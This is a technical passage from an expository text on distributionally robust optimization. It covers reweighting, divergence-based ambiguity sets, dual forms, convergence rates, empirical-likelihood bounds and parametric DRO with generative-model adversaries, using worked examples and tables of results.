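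These theorems assume linear or extremely wide models and unlimited training time. Real networks meet neither condition exactly, but experiments show a similar pattern. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that weights strongly affected the model early in training, but that the effect later faded for most weight ratios up to 256 to 1. An ℓ2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

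Weights can still matter early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on two common digits with 100 images each and two rare ones with 10 each. Ordinary training learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed 183 steps for the rare ones. With reweighting, the network learned to distinguish all four digits by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, ordinary training takes about √R times as long to separate two rare classes as two common ones, where R is the ratio of the class sizes. Reweighting removes this delay but leaves the final solution unchanged.

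Weights also matter when the trainable part of a model is too small to fit the data perfectly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, consider retraining only the last layer of a network, with d inputs to that layer and n > d examples. For two Gaussian classes and squared loss, they derive the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal:

weight = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ), with δ = d/n

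Here π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and common classes. If the rare class is 20% of the data and δ = 0.2, the right weight is 7, but the usual choice, the ratio of the class sizes, is 4. If δ is above 2π₊, no finite weight makes the error rates equal.

Another option is to replace the logistic loss, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues do, with one that falls more slowly, as a power of the margin. The direction that a linear classifier approaches then does depend on the weights. In experiments with neural networks, this loss beat reweighted cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, by up to 9% in test accuracy. Reweighting can therefore help overparameterised models, but it needs early stopping, strong regularisation or a suitable loss. Even early stopping may not be enough. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark comparisons on real applications in which it brought no significant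 improvement over ordinary training.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu and colleagues identified a separate limitation with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correctly classified one, so its average is the error rate. The limitation holds even without a perfect fit, and even if p is not replaced with p̂.

To raise the error rate, the adversary must move weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. Because f is convex, it does this with the least divergence by multiplying the weight of every misclassified example by the same factor. The worst-case error rate therefore depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate, not through which examples it gets wrong. With a KL radius of 0.044, for instance, the adversary can raise an error rate from 10% to 20%, or from 5% to about 12.7%. The worst-case rate increases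 with the ordinary rate until it reaches 100%, so minimising one minimises the other as long as the worst case is below 100%. Classifiers whose worst-case rate is 100% all have the same robust objective value, even if their ordinary error rates differ.

In practice, training uses a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that for a broad class of such losses, robust training still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. The result assumes access to the true p and a model that can represent any function, so it doesn't cover restricted models.

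Their third theorem covers restricted models with a single real-valued output, such as binary classifiers. It shows that any stationary point of the plug-in objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. For KL this follows from the exponential weights, because the gradient Σ e^(ℓ_i/λ) ∇ℓ_i is also the gradient of Σ λe^(ℓ_i/λ). With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and λ = 1, the steeper loss is 1 + e^(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Robust training then replaces the logistic loss with another standard classification loss that is more sensitive to outliers. This may change a restricted model's decision boundary, but it is not guaranteed to make the model more robust in terms of classification errors. In regression, where training and testing often use the same loss, the steeper loss can make the model more robust.

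Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets and measured the worst-case error when the proportions of the classes change. Unrestricted reweighting did worse than ordinary training on five of them, better on two and the same on one. They then required all examples in a class to share the same weight, so that the adversary could no longer single out misclassified examples. On a letter-recognition dataset, this reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% with ordinary training to 22.5%, while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The improvement depends on the modeller choosing groups that match the actual shift.

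### Subpopulations, new domains and perturbed inputs

Reweighting is what the modeller needs for a subpopulation shift, where the test distribution is p restricted to one group, such as the tweets written in one dialect. If the group has probability α under p, its distribution has a density ratio of 1/α inside the group and 0 outside, so it is absolutely continuous with respect to p and its KL divergence from p is log(1/α). A KL ball of radius log(1/α) around p therefore contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, even if nobody has recorded group membership. Outcome 3 is such a group, with α = 0.10, so the adversary around p could reach it at a radius of log 10.

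*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves similar guarantees for other measures. The expected loss on the worst group is at most the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the population. The conditional value-at-risk is in turn at most the worst-case expected loss over a suitable chi-squared ball.

With continuous data, a group's distribution isn't absolutely continuous with respect to p̂, so no KL ball around p̂ contains it. A reweighted sample can still approximate the group in the same way that p̂ approximates p. If r is the density ratio of the group to p, the weighted average (1/n) Σ r(z_i) ℓ(z_i) needs only draws from p, and for a fixed model it approaches the group's expected loss as the sample grows. The conditions for this belong with the statistical guarantees of the plug-in objective.

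Reweighting helps a group only if the sample contains enough of its members. Weights can make the 56 images of waterbirds on land count for more, but they can't add new ones. Even with a strong penalty, the group DRO model of Sagawa and colleagues was 15.4 points less accurate on test images than on training images for the smallest group. For the largest group, the gap was 1.0 point.

Reweighting is unsuitable when the test data come from a new domain. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, gives the example of a state government that wants to decide who should enter an employment programme but only has data from a trial in another state. Economic conditions differ, so people with the same characteristics may have earnings that nobody in the trial had. If so, the target distribution isn't absolutely continuous with respect to the source distribution,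 so the density ratio between them doesn't exist, and collecting more data from the trial state wouldn't change that.

A reweighting adversary also can't represent small perturbations of the training inputs. If a camera adds a little noise to every photograph, each new image may be very close to a training image without being identical to it. No weighting of the original images produces the noisy ones, however small the noise. The same is true of typing errors and small changes that an attacker makes to an image, unless the training set already contains examples of them.

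### Weight on mislabelled examples

The exponential weights can also make the adversary overemphasize some examples in the sample. An example may have a high loss because it belongs to a neglected group or because its label is wrong. If 1% of the training examples are mislabelled and have a loss of 5, while the rest have a loss of 0.1, the mislabelled examples receive 58% of the total weight at λ = 1.

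*DORO* reports this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Two DRO methods had lower and much less stable test accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst demographic group. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples over five rounds, choosing those on which an ordinary model had the highest loss. DRO then became accurate and stable. This may also have removed difficult examples with correct labels, so a second test gives clearer evidence. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became much less accurate and less stable.

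Their remedy, also called DORO, leaves out a chosen fraction of the highest-loss examples at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. It improved results on COMPAS, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) shows that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The loss alone also doesn't distinguish a mislabelled tweet from a correctly labelled one in a rare dialect, so leaving out the highest-loss examples may remove both.

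## When does the substitution still give the right answer?

An ambiguity set around p̂ can exclude p and still give almost the same worst-case loss as a set around p. For example, if a model's loss is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sets use Pearson's chi-squared with radius 0.2, the worst case around p is the mean loss plus √(0.2 × variance), which is 0.5 + √(0.2/12) = 0.629. The worst case around p̂ uses the same formula with the sample's mean and variance, which approach 0.5 and 1/12 as the sample grows. The plug-in value therefore approaches 0.629, even though the divergence of p from p̂ is infinite at every sample size and the two sets have no distribution in common.

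### The dual form

A second formula for the worst case, its dual form, explains why this works. As before, describe the adversary by a weighting function L = dq/dp. Around p, the adversary's problem is to

maximise E_p[Lℓ] subject to E_p[f(L)] ≤ ρ, E_p[L] = 1 and L ≥ 0.

Give the divergence limit a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and the requirement that the weights average 1 a multiplier η. The objective becomes

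E_p[ L(ℓ − η) − λf(L) ] + λρ + η

For fixed λ and η, the weight at one point no longer affects the weight at any other, so the adversary can maximise the expression in brackets at each point separately. Its largest value is λf*((ℓ − η)/λ), where f*(s) is the maximum of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0 and is called the convex conjugate of f. Every choice of λ and η gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the smallest of these bounds is exact:

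worst case = inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of { E_p[ λf*((ℓ − η)/λ) ] + λρ + η }

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take this result from Ben-Tal and colleagues and from Alexander Shapiro, and base their analysis of the plug-in objective on it. For KL, f*(s) = e^(s−1), and minimising over η gives the exponential formula from the previous section.

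The dual form needs only draws from p, not its density, because p appears only in the average of a known function of the loss. Replacing p with p̂ therefore changes the true average into a sample average, as in ordinary training. The original problem looks hopeless because it involves measuring how far a particular q is from p̂, which the dual form does not require.

The formula assumes q ≪ p. Liu and colleagues derive a version for sets that also let the adversary add new outcomes, such as a full KL(p̂‖q) ball. Their version adds one constraint, ℓ_max − η ≤ λf^∞, where ℓ_max is the highest loss on any possible outcome. The modeller has to supply ℓ_max.

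For a fixed model, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the plug-in value converges to the true worst case with probability 1 if E_p[f*(|ℓ|)] is finite. The reweighted average for a single group, from the previous section, is a simpler case. It converges if the group's expected loss is finite, but its accuracy depends on only about αn of the n examples, where α is the group's share of the population. For a 10% group in a sample of 1,000, that is about 100 examples.

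### Two different uses of the same objective

Duchi and Namkoong distinguish two reasons for minimising a plug-in objective. One is that the modeller expects the data distribution to change and wants protection against shifts up to a certain size. The radius ρ is then that size, and it stays fixed however much data arrives.

A modeller who expects the data distribution to stay the same may still want an upper confidence bound on E_p[ℓ], because the average loss on the sample could be too low by chance. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so the radius should shrink too, in proportion to 1/n.

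A radius chosen for a confidence bound can be too small to protect against distribution shift. For example, a standard 95% confidence bound based on KL(p̂‖q) has a radius of 1.92/n. In the four-outcome example, the candidate that doubles the probability of outcome 3 has a divergence KL(p‖q) of 0.039. Once n passes about 50, the radius is below 0.039 and the bound does not protect against this shift.

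### How quickly the plug-in value converges

For shifts of fixed size, Duchi and Namkoong study the Cressie–Read divergences with parameter k > 1 (the parameter called β earlier):

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

At k = 2 the divergence is half of Pearson's chi-squared, and as k approaches 1 it becomes KL(q‖p). For this family, minimising over λ leaves a dual form with one unknown:

worst case = inf over η of { (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · E_p[ (ℓ − η)₊^k* ]^(1/k*) + η }, where k* = k/(k − 1)

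The subscript + means that losses below η count as zero, so the objective depends on a k*-th moment of the losses above η. As k approaches 1, k* grows without limit, and rare, very high losses dominate the moment.

If losses lie between 0 and M, the gap between the plug-in value and the true worst case for a fixed model is, with high probability, at most a constant times

n^(−1/max(k*, 2))

up to logarithmic factors. At k = 2, k* is also 2 and the gap shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average. Halving it takes four times as much data. At k = 1.25, k* is 5 and the gap shrinks like n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much.

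The constants are large. For k = 2, ρ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the explicit bound on the gap at 90% confidence is about 3.5M, although neither value can exceed M. The result shows how the error falls with more data, but not how large it is in a given application.

Duchi and Namkoong also prove lower bounds that match these rates in n, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction uses losses that are either 0 or M, where M is rare but strongly affects the worst case. If M has probability 1/n, about 37% of samples of size n contain no loss equal to M, and in those samples the plug-in worst case is 0 at any radius. The table gives the true worst case at ρ = 0.5, which is also the error in those samples.

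| Sample size n | Probability of loss M | True worst case, k = 2 | True worst case, k = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.010M | 0.046M |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001M | 0.016M |

This is the same problem as the missing outcome 3, and it becomes less likely as the sample grows. With 100 times more data, the error falls by a factor of 10 at k = 2, but by a factor of less than 3 at k = 1.25.

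The lower bounds apply to every method of estimating the worst case from n draws, so replacing p with p̂ doesn't cause the slow rate. Similar bounds hold for choosing a model instead of evaluating one. But these bounds are for the hardest distributions. For a single well-behaved p, Duchi and Namkoong show that the fitted parameters converge at the usual 1/√n rate even when k is below 2. Their result requires a unique best parameter, a smooth objective and finite moments of the loss up to order 2k*.

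### Sample sizes for classification errors

For the 0–1 loss, there are now nearly exact answers. As Hu and colleagues showed, the worst-case error rate depends on a classifier only through its ordinary error rate e. At k = 2 it is

e + √(2ρe(1 − e))

until it reaches 1. Ordinary and robust training can therefore choose the same classifier, as the previous section explained.

However, the modeller needs more data for a robust guarantee because this curve is steep near zero. At ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 0.01% becomes a worst-case rate of 1%, and an ordinary rate of 1% becomes 11%. To guarantee a low worst-case rate, the modeller must know that the ordinary rate is far lower.

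Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, work out how many examples this takes. Their answer depends on the VC dimension d of the set of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that these classifiers can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the set makes no errors under p, then reaching a worst-case error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ takes a number of examples of order

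max( 1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^k* ) · (d + log(1/δ))

If no classifier is perfect, the aim is to come within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case rate. The first factor then becomes max( 1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^max(k*, 2) ), up to logarithmic factors.

At k = 2 and a fixed radius, robustness raises the required sample size from order 1/ε to order 1/ε² when a perfect classifier exists. When none exists, the required sample size is of order 1/ε² with or without robustness, though a large radius multiplies this by an additional factor. At k = 1.25, the robust requirement is of order 1/ε⁵ whether or not a perfect classifier exists. Ordinary training achieves all these rates up to logarithmic factors.

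For chi-squared balls without a perfect classifier, Zhou and Liu had left a gap between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴, which the new bounds close. As ρ goes to zero, the new bounds also approach the ordinary requirements, while Duchi and Namkoong's explicit bound becomes infinite.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the KL case open, but they suspect that the number of examples needed may grow faster than any power of 1/ε. Under KL, when the ordinary error rate e is small, the worst-case error rate is roughly ρ/log(1/e), which falls very slowly as e shrinks. At ρ = 0.1, an ordinary error rate of one in a million has a worst case of 1.2%, and one in a trillion still has a worst case of 0.47%.

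### When the true worst case is infinite

All these rates assume bounded losses. If losses have no upper limit, the true worst case can be infinite even though the plug-in value looks ordinary. Duchi and Namkoong note that the worst case under KL is finite only if the loss has a moment generating function, here meaning that E_p[e^(ℓ/λ)] is finite for some λ > 0.

Suppose the loss ℓ exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so it poses no problem for ordinary training. But e^(t/λ) grows much faster than 1/t³ shrinks, so the expectation of e^(ℓ/λ) is infinite for every λ > 0. The worst-case expected loss around p is therefore infinite at every positive radius.

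The adversary does this by moving a little probability far into the tail. At a radius of 0.1, it can raise the probability of a loss above 1,000 from one in a billion to about 0.7%, which adds at least 6.8 to the expected loss. It can instead raise the probability of a loss above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 0.3%, which adds at least 2,900. KL increases only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so the adversary can always raise the expected loss more by moving probability further out.

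The plug-in value can't exceed the largest loss in the sample, which is typically about 11 for 1,000 draws and 113 for a million, so it is finite at every n. It grows without limit as n increases, but a modeller with one data set sees only one finite number. The substitution fails here even though the dual form is correct, because the average being estimated from the sample is infinite.

Switching to a Cressie–Read divergence makes the worst case finite if the loss has a finite k*-th moment, which for this loss means k > 1.5. At k = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the worst case is 1.89.

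### Confidence bounds from sets that never contain p

The usual argument for a confidence bound on E_p[ℓ] relies on coverage. If the ambiguity set contains p with 95% probability, the worst case over the set is at least E_p[ℓ] with at least that probability. This argument is valid, but coverage is a stronger condition than the modeller needs. A set that contains p gives a bound for every loss function at once, and the modeller may care about only one.

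Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that a much smaller set is enough. It contains all weights w₁, …, w_n on the data points that satisfy

−(1/n) Σ log(n w_i) ≤ 3.84/(2n) and Σ w_i = 1

This is a KL(p̂‖q) ball restricted to distributions that put all their weight on the sample points. The number 3.84 is the 95th percentile of the square of a standard normal variable. With continuous data, the set never contains p. But the interval between the lowest and highest average loss under distributions in the set contains E_p[ℓ] with a probability that approaches 95% as n grows, provided that the loss has a finite, non-zero variance.

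The proof relies on empirical likelihood, a method that the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988. It treats the product w₁ × … × w_n as the likelihood of the sample, which is highest when every weight is 1/n. To test whether a number μ could be the true expected loss, consider all weights that give an average loss of μ and find the ones with the highest likelihood. Dividing that likelihood by the one for equal weights gives a ratio:

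R(μ) = max { Π (n w_i) : Σ w_i ℓ_i = μ, Σ w_i = 1 }

Owen proved that at the true expected loss, −2 log R(μ) behaves in large samples like the square of a standard normal variable. A 5% test therefore rejects μ when −2 log R(μ) is above 3.84. If −2 log R(μ) is at most 3.84, some weights in Lam's set give an average loss of exactly μ. The interval from the lowest to the highest weighted average therefore contains the values that the test doesn't reject. The set only has to contain some reweighting of the sample with the same expected loss as p, not p itself.

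When losses are bounded and n is large, the upper end of the interval is close to the textbook bound, the sample mean plus 1.96 standard errors. The robust version has a computational advantage because it stays convex in the decision if the loss is convex. The textbook bound contains a standard deviation, which can make it nonconvex even then.

Lam compared the two kinds of set on a newsvendor problem, in which the seller orders 30 units before knowing demand. Demand averaged about 20, and the number of values it could take was set between 5 and 20. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Lam drew 30 observations and computed a nominal 95% interval for the expected loss.

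With balls large enough to contain p 95% of the time in large samples, the interval contained the true expected loss in 99.6% of repetitions for 5 demand values and in 100% for 10 or more. With the smaller set, it did so in about 94% to 95% of repetitions, much like the textbook interval.

The covering balls were too large because they allowed for error in every probability separately. For 20 demand values, the radius was 0.50, compared with 0.064 for the smaller set. The smaller radius doesn't depend on the number of demand values, because the modeller estimates only one quantity.

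In a second test, demand was continuous, so the set never contained the true distribution. The interval contained the true expected loss in 91.9% of repetitions with 20 observations, 92.8% with 30 and 94.5% with 50. The textbook interval contained it in 96.1%, 96.4% and 94.3%. Lam's guarantee holds only for large samples, and in small ones the interval can be too narrow.

The four-outcome example shows how badly a very small sample can do. With the sample {0, 0, 1, 2}, the radius is 0.48 and the upper end of the interval is 1.56, which is below the true expected loss of 1.65.

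### When the sample also chooses the decision

Owen's theorem applies to a loss function that the modeller fixed before seeing the data. In training, the modeller uses the data to choose a model with a low plug-in value. This favours models whose losses happen to be too low on the sample, a bias known in operations research as the optimizer's curse.

Robust training chooses from infinitely many models. A bound that fails on 5% of samples for each fixed model can fail far more often for the chosen one, because different models fail on different samples. If the bounds for 100 models failed independently, the probability that all 100 held would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

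Liu and colleagues construct a case in which the bound fails at the chosen decision every time. The data are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is

ℓ(x, ξ) = x² sin(ξ/x), with ℓ(0, ξ) = 0

This loss is continuous in both x and ξ. Since the sine is an odd function and the data are symmetric around 0, the true expected loss is 0 for every decision.

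Fix a sample ξ₁, …, ξ_n and consider decisions of the form x = 1/(2πk), with k a whole number. The losses on the sample are x² sin(2πkξ_i). A theorem from number theory implies that, with probability 1, some k makes all n sines as close to −1 as desired. For that k, every training loss is almost −x², the lowest value possible at that x.

The ambiguity set in this example is a full KL(p̂‖q) ball of radius r, so the adversary may leave the sample. It must still keep a probability of at least e^(−r) on the training points, where the loss is about −x². Elsewhere the loss is at most x². The worst case is therefore at most about

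x² (1 − 2e^(−r))

which is negative for any r below log 2 = 0.693. Minimising the worst case thus leads to a decision with a negative supposed upper bound, although its true expected loss is 0. This happens with probability 1 at every sample size. For larger radii, Liu and colleagues change the loss so that its troughs are deeper than its peaks are high, and the bound again fails for some decision with probability 1.

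For each fixed decision, by contrast, the same bound is very reliable. Van Parys and colleagues proved earlier that if the loss is continuous, the probability of failure falls roughly like e^(−rn) or faster.

The error in the counterexample is tiny, because it can't exceed x² and x has to be very small to align the sines. With ten data points, the first k that brings every sine below −0.9 is typically in the hundreds of millions, which makes x² less than 10⁻¹⁷. The error also vanishes as n grows, because the loss is continuous on a closed and bounded region and so the sample averages converge to the true ones uniformly over all decisions. The example still refutes the claim that the plug-in value is an upper bound with high probability.

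### Conditions that restore the guarantee

Lam enlarges the set to cover all decisions at once, replacing 3.84 with the 95% quantile of the largest of many correlated squared normal variables, one for each decision. For a single decision variable, this quantile depends on a length L, which measures how much the standardised loss changes over the range of decisions. Under Lam's approximation, L = 10 raises 3.84 to about 8.5, which makes the interval roughly 50% wider.

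The substitution works only if the family of loss functions is a Donsker class, which means roughly that the central limit theorem holds for all its members simultaneously. The family is Donsker if the loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the decision. The constant may depend on the data point but must have a finite second moment.

The loss in the counterexample passes this test, because its slope in x is never more than 3. But it violates another of Lam's conditions, which requires that the variation of the loss not shrink to zero for any decision. As x approaches 0, the loss becomes almost constant, so the margin that the ambiguity set adds disappears. Meanwhile, the rescaled losses sin(ξ/x) oscillate ever faster and can match almost any pattern in the sample. Restricting x to values above 0.1 would satisfy both conditions.

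Duchi and Namkoong's condition for protection against shifts of fixed size is that a limited number of loss functions can closely approximate the whole family at every data point. If the loss changes smoothly with d parameters, their bound on the fitted model's excess worst-case loss grows roughly as √d. For the 0–1 loss, a finite VC dimension is enough.

If the set of possible outcomes is finite, no condition on the loss is necessary. As the sample grows, the probability that a full KL(p̂‖q) ball of fixed radius contains p approaches 1, and whenever the ball contains p, the bound holds for every decision. Liu and colleagues show that for finite outcomes this ball is also the smallest closed, convex set that keeps the probability of failure below about e^(−rn) for every loss. For continuous data, they recover a similar guarantee by smoothing the divergence with a small transport distance.

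Bounds that depend on the number of parameters are uninformative for large neural networks. When d exceeds n, Duchi and Namkoong's bound is larger than M, the highest possible loss.

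## How can a generative model be the adversary when its divergence from the sample is infinite?

The dual form works for an adversary that can choose any weights. It doesn't apply when the adversary is a language model q_ψ, and then KL(q_ψ‖p̂) is infinite whatever its parameters ψ are. In 2021, Michel and colleagues nevertheless trained adversaries of this kind, using a method they call parametric DRO (P-DRO). Its objective is

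min over θ of [ max over ψ with KL(q_ψ‖p) ≤ κ of E_{q_ψ}[ℓ_θ] ]

where κ is the radius. Solving this problem directly requires p's density. P-DRO replaces it with a series of approximations that need only draws from p.

### Why use a generative model?

Michel and colleagues argue that researchers had mostly used simple ambiguity sets because the inner maximum had to be easy to compute. With a generative adversary, the modeller can shape the set by choosing the adversary's architecture.

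A generative adversary also has to spread probability over similar examples. An adversary with a separate weight for every tweet can single out one mislabelled tweet. A language model that raises the probability of one tweet usually raises the probability of similar tweets, so it is better suited to finding a neglected dialect. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) suggests this as a reason such adversaries outperform those that weight each example separately.

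Transport distances also let the adversary put probability on examples outside the training sample, but they require a distance between examples. For text, as Michel notes, there is no standard way to measure how similar two sentences are.

### Training the classifier

If we train the classifier on sentences drawn from q_ψ, we can estimate its loss under the adversary, E_{q_ψ}[ℓ_θ], without p's density. Michel and colleagues decided against this because the classifier would learn only from generated sentences, and a poor adversary would produce invalid ones. They instead use the density-ratio identity to keep the real training examples and weight each one by q_ψ/p.

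These weights contain the unknown density of p. Michel and colleagues replace it with q_ψ0, the generative model that fits the training data best by maximum likelihood. The classifier then minimises

E_p̂[ (q_ψ/q_ψ0) ℓ_θ ]

This needs only training examples and two models whose probabilities we can compute. The adversary starts at ψ = ψ0, where every weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in ordinary training.

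### The adversary's target distribution

Keeping a neural network inside a KL ball is difficult, because each update may take it outside and finding the nearest point in the ball is itself a hard problem. P-DRO therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty of fixed strength τ, and the adversary maximises

E_{q_ψ}[ℓ_θ] − τ KL(q_ψ‖p)

To see which distribution this favours, define

q*(z) = p(z) e^{ℓ_θ(z)/τ} / Z, with Z = E_p[e^{ℓ_θ/τ}]

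Taking logarithms gives log p = log q* − ℓ_θ/τ + log Z. Substituting this into the penalty cancels the expected loss and leaves

E_{q_ψ}[ℓ_θ] − τ KL(q_ψ‖p) = −τ KL(q_ψ‖q*) + τ log Z

Since Z doesn't depend on ψ, the best adversary is the member of the model family with the smallest KL(q_ψ‖q*). An unrestricted adversary would choose q* itself, which is p reweighted exponentially, exactly as in ordinary KL-based DRO.

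Michel and colleagues had already replaced q_ψ/p with q_ψ/q_ψ0, so in their version the loss in the exponent of q* is multiplied by p/q_ψ0. They treat this unknown ratio as a constant. It would be 1 everywhere if the fitted model were perfect, but a language model can be far off on the probability of an individual sentence.

### Reversing the divergence

The remaining problem is to minimise

KL(q_ψ‖q*) = E_{q_ψ}[log q_ψ] − E_{q_ψ}[log q*]

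The second term draws sentences from the adversary and looks up q*, which contains p's density. If p̂ replaces p, then q* is zero outside the sample and the divergence is infinite. The gradients are also very noisy, because ψ determines which sentences the average is over. Michel and colleagues therefore swap the arguments:

KL(q*‖q_ψ) = E_{q*}[log q*] − E_{q*}[log q_ψ]

The first term doesn't depend on ψ, so training can ignore it. An average under q* is an average under p with weights e^{ℓ_θ/τ}/Z, so the second term becomes the adversary's loss:

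L_adv(ψ) = −(1/Z) E_p[ e^{ℓ_θ/τ} log q_ψ ]

Here p appears only as a source of draws, both in the expectation and in Z. We can now replace it with p̂:

L_adv(ψ) = −Σ w_i log q_ψ(z_i), with w_i = e^{ℓ_i/τ} / Σ_j e^{ℓ_j/τ}

If all the weights were equal, this would be ordinary maximum likelihood. P-DRO's adversary is therefore a language model trained in the usual way on a reweighted training set, with the same weights a reweighting adversary would use.

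Computing Z exactly would require the loss on every training example at every step, so Michel and colleagues instead average e^{ℓ_θ/τ} over the last few minibatches. An average over too few minibatches can miss rare examples with very large weights, while one over too many includes losses from outdated versions of the classifier.

| Where p's density appears | What P-DRO does |
|---|---|
| The weight q_ψ/p in the classifier's loss | Uses q_ψ/q_ψ0 |
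| The constraint KL(q_ψ‖p) ≤ κ | Uses a penalty, which it then rewrites in terms of q* |
| The factor p/q_ψ0 in the exponent of q* | Treats it as a constant |
| The value of log q* at points drawn from q_ψ | Reverses the divergence |

For continuous data, the reversed divergence remains infinite after p̂ replaces p. As in ordinary maximum likelihood, the infinity comes entirely from the term that doesn't depend on ψ, so dropping that term leaves a usable loss. A very flexible density model can still push this loss towards −∞ by placing ever narrower peaks on the training points. For text, both terms are finite.

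### The four-outcome example again

A very simple generative model, with q_a(z) proportional to a^z, shows what each player learns. The probability of each outcome is a times that of the one before it. Maximum likelihood sets a so that the model's mean outcome equals the sample mean.

For the sample {0, 0, 1, 2}, the average is 0.75 and a is 0.51. With τ = 1, the exponential weights raise the average to 1.45, and the adversary's best a is 0.96.

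| Outcome | Loss | Sample | Reweighted sample | Fitted model q_ψ0 | Adversary q_ψ | Ratio q_ψ/q_ψ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 3.36 |
| Expected loss | | 0.75 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 3.08 | |

The adversary gives outcome 3 a probability of 23%, although the sample doesn't contain it. This model family can't make outcome 2 more likely relative to outcome 0 without also making outcome 3 more likely. The adversary would be the same if outcome 3 had a loss of 0 instead of 10, because its training uses only losses on the sample.

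The classifier doesn't train on outcome 3 either. Its training loss is the average loss over the sample, weighted by the ratios in the last column: 0.25 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.79 × 2 = 1.13. The expected loss under the adversary is 3.08, and most of that comes from outcome 3. The weights also average 0.94 over the sample instead of 1.

P-DRO therefore lets the adversary assign probability outside the sample, but the classifier still trains only on reweighted training examples, so it never trains on kinds of examples that the training set lacks. The generative model matters because it gives similar examples similar weights.

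### What the reversal costs

Minimising either direction of KL gives q* when q_ψ can match it exactly, but otherwise the two minimisers can be very different. Suppose q* is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred on −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the adversary is a single normal distribution with the same variance. Minimising KL(q_ψ‖q*) places the adversary close to one of the two centres, where the divergence is about 0.69. Minimising KL(q*‖q_ψ) places it at 0, the overall mean, where q* has very little probability and the original divergence KL(q_ψ‖q*) is about 2.7.

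Michel and colleagues call the reversal "a rather crude approximation". After the reversal, the adversary no longer maximises the penalised expected loss, so the classifier's loss is not an upper bound on any particular quantity.

More flexible adversaries don't solve this problem. In the four-outcome example, a model with a separate probability for each outcome would match the reweighted sample exactly and assign outcome 3 zero probability. A language model that minimised L_adv perfectly would likewise match the reweighted training sentences and assign zero probability to all others. P-DRO differs from ordinary reweighting only because the adversary's architecture, or its limited training, prevents a perfect fit.

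The reversal makes training much more stable. Michel and colleagues tested this on 10,000 points from two normally distributed groups, one 50 times as common as the other. The classifier was a logistic regression, which couldn't fit both groups because they needed different decision boundaries. The adversary was a normal distribution with fixed variance, so only its mean could change. They ran each method ten times, and the table shows the mean accuracies with standard deviations.

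| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.66 ± 0.10 | 49.75 ± 0.05 |
| P-DRO without a constraint | 49.97 ± 0.10 | 49.85 ± 0.10 |
| P-DRO with a KL constraint | 76.63 ± 9.93 | 58.41 ± 9.25 |
| P-DRO with the reversed loss | 76.97 ± 0.43 | 64.32 ± 1.31 |

Without a constraint, training diverged every time. The KL constraint prevented this, but the results still varied widely between runs. The reversed loss had the highest worst-group accuracy and a much smaller spread. This may be partly because L_adv has a simple solution for this adversary, where the best centre is the weighted average of the training points, Σ w_i x_i.

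This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reversal, because the last method also replaces the constraint with a penalty. The KL constraint kept the adversary close to q_ψ0 instead of p, whose divergence from the adversary has no simple formula here. KL is the same in both directions for two normal distributions with the same variance, so reversing the arguments would not have changed that constraint.

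### Choosing when to stop

Ordinary training often stops when the average validation loss stops improving, but Michel and colleagues found that this rule works poorly for P-DRO on BiasedSST, a sentiment task they built from film reviews. They added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier that relies only on this marker is right 95% of the time, but wrong on every positive review with the marker and every negative review without it.

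They therefore saved the adversaries from different points in training and scored each classifier by its highest reweighted validation loss:

max over saved ψ of (1/m) Σ (q_ψ(z_i)/q_ψ0(z_i)) ℓ_θ(z_i)

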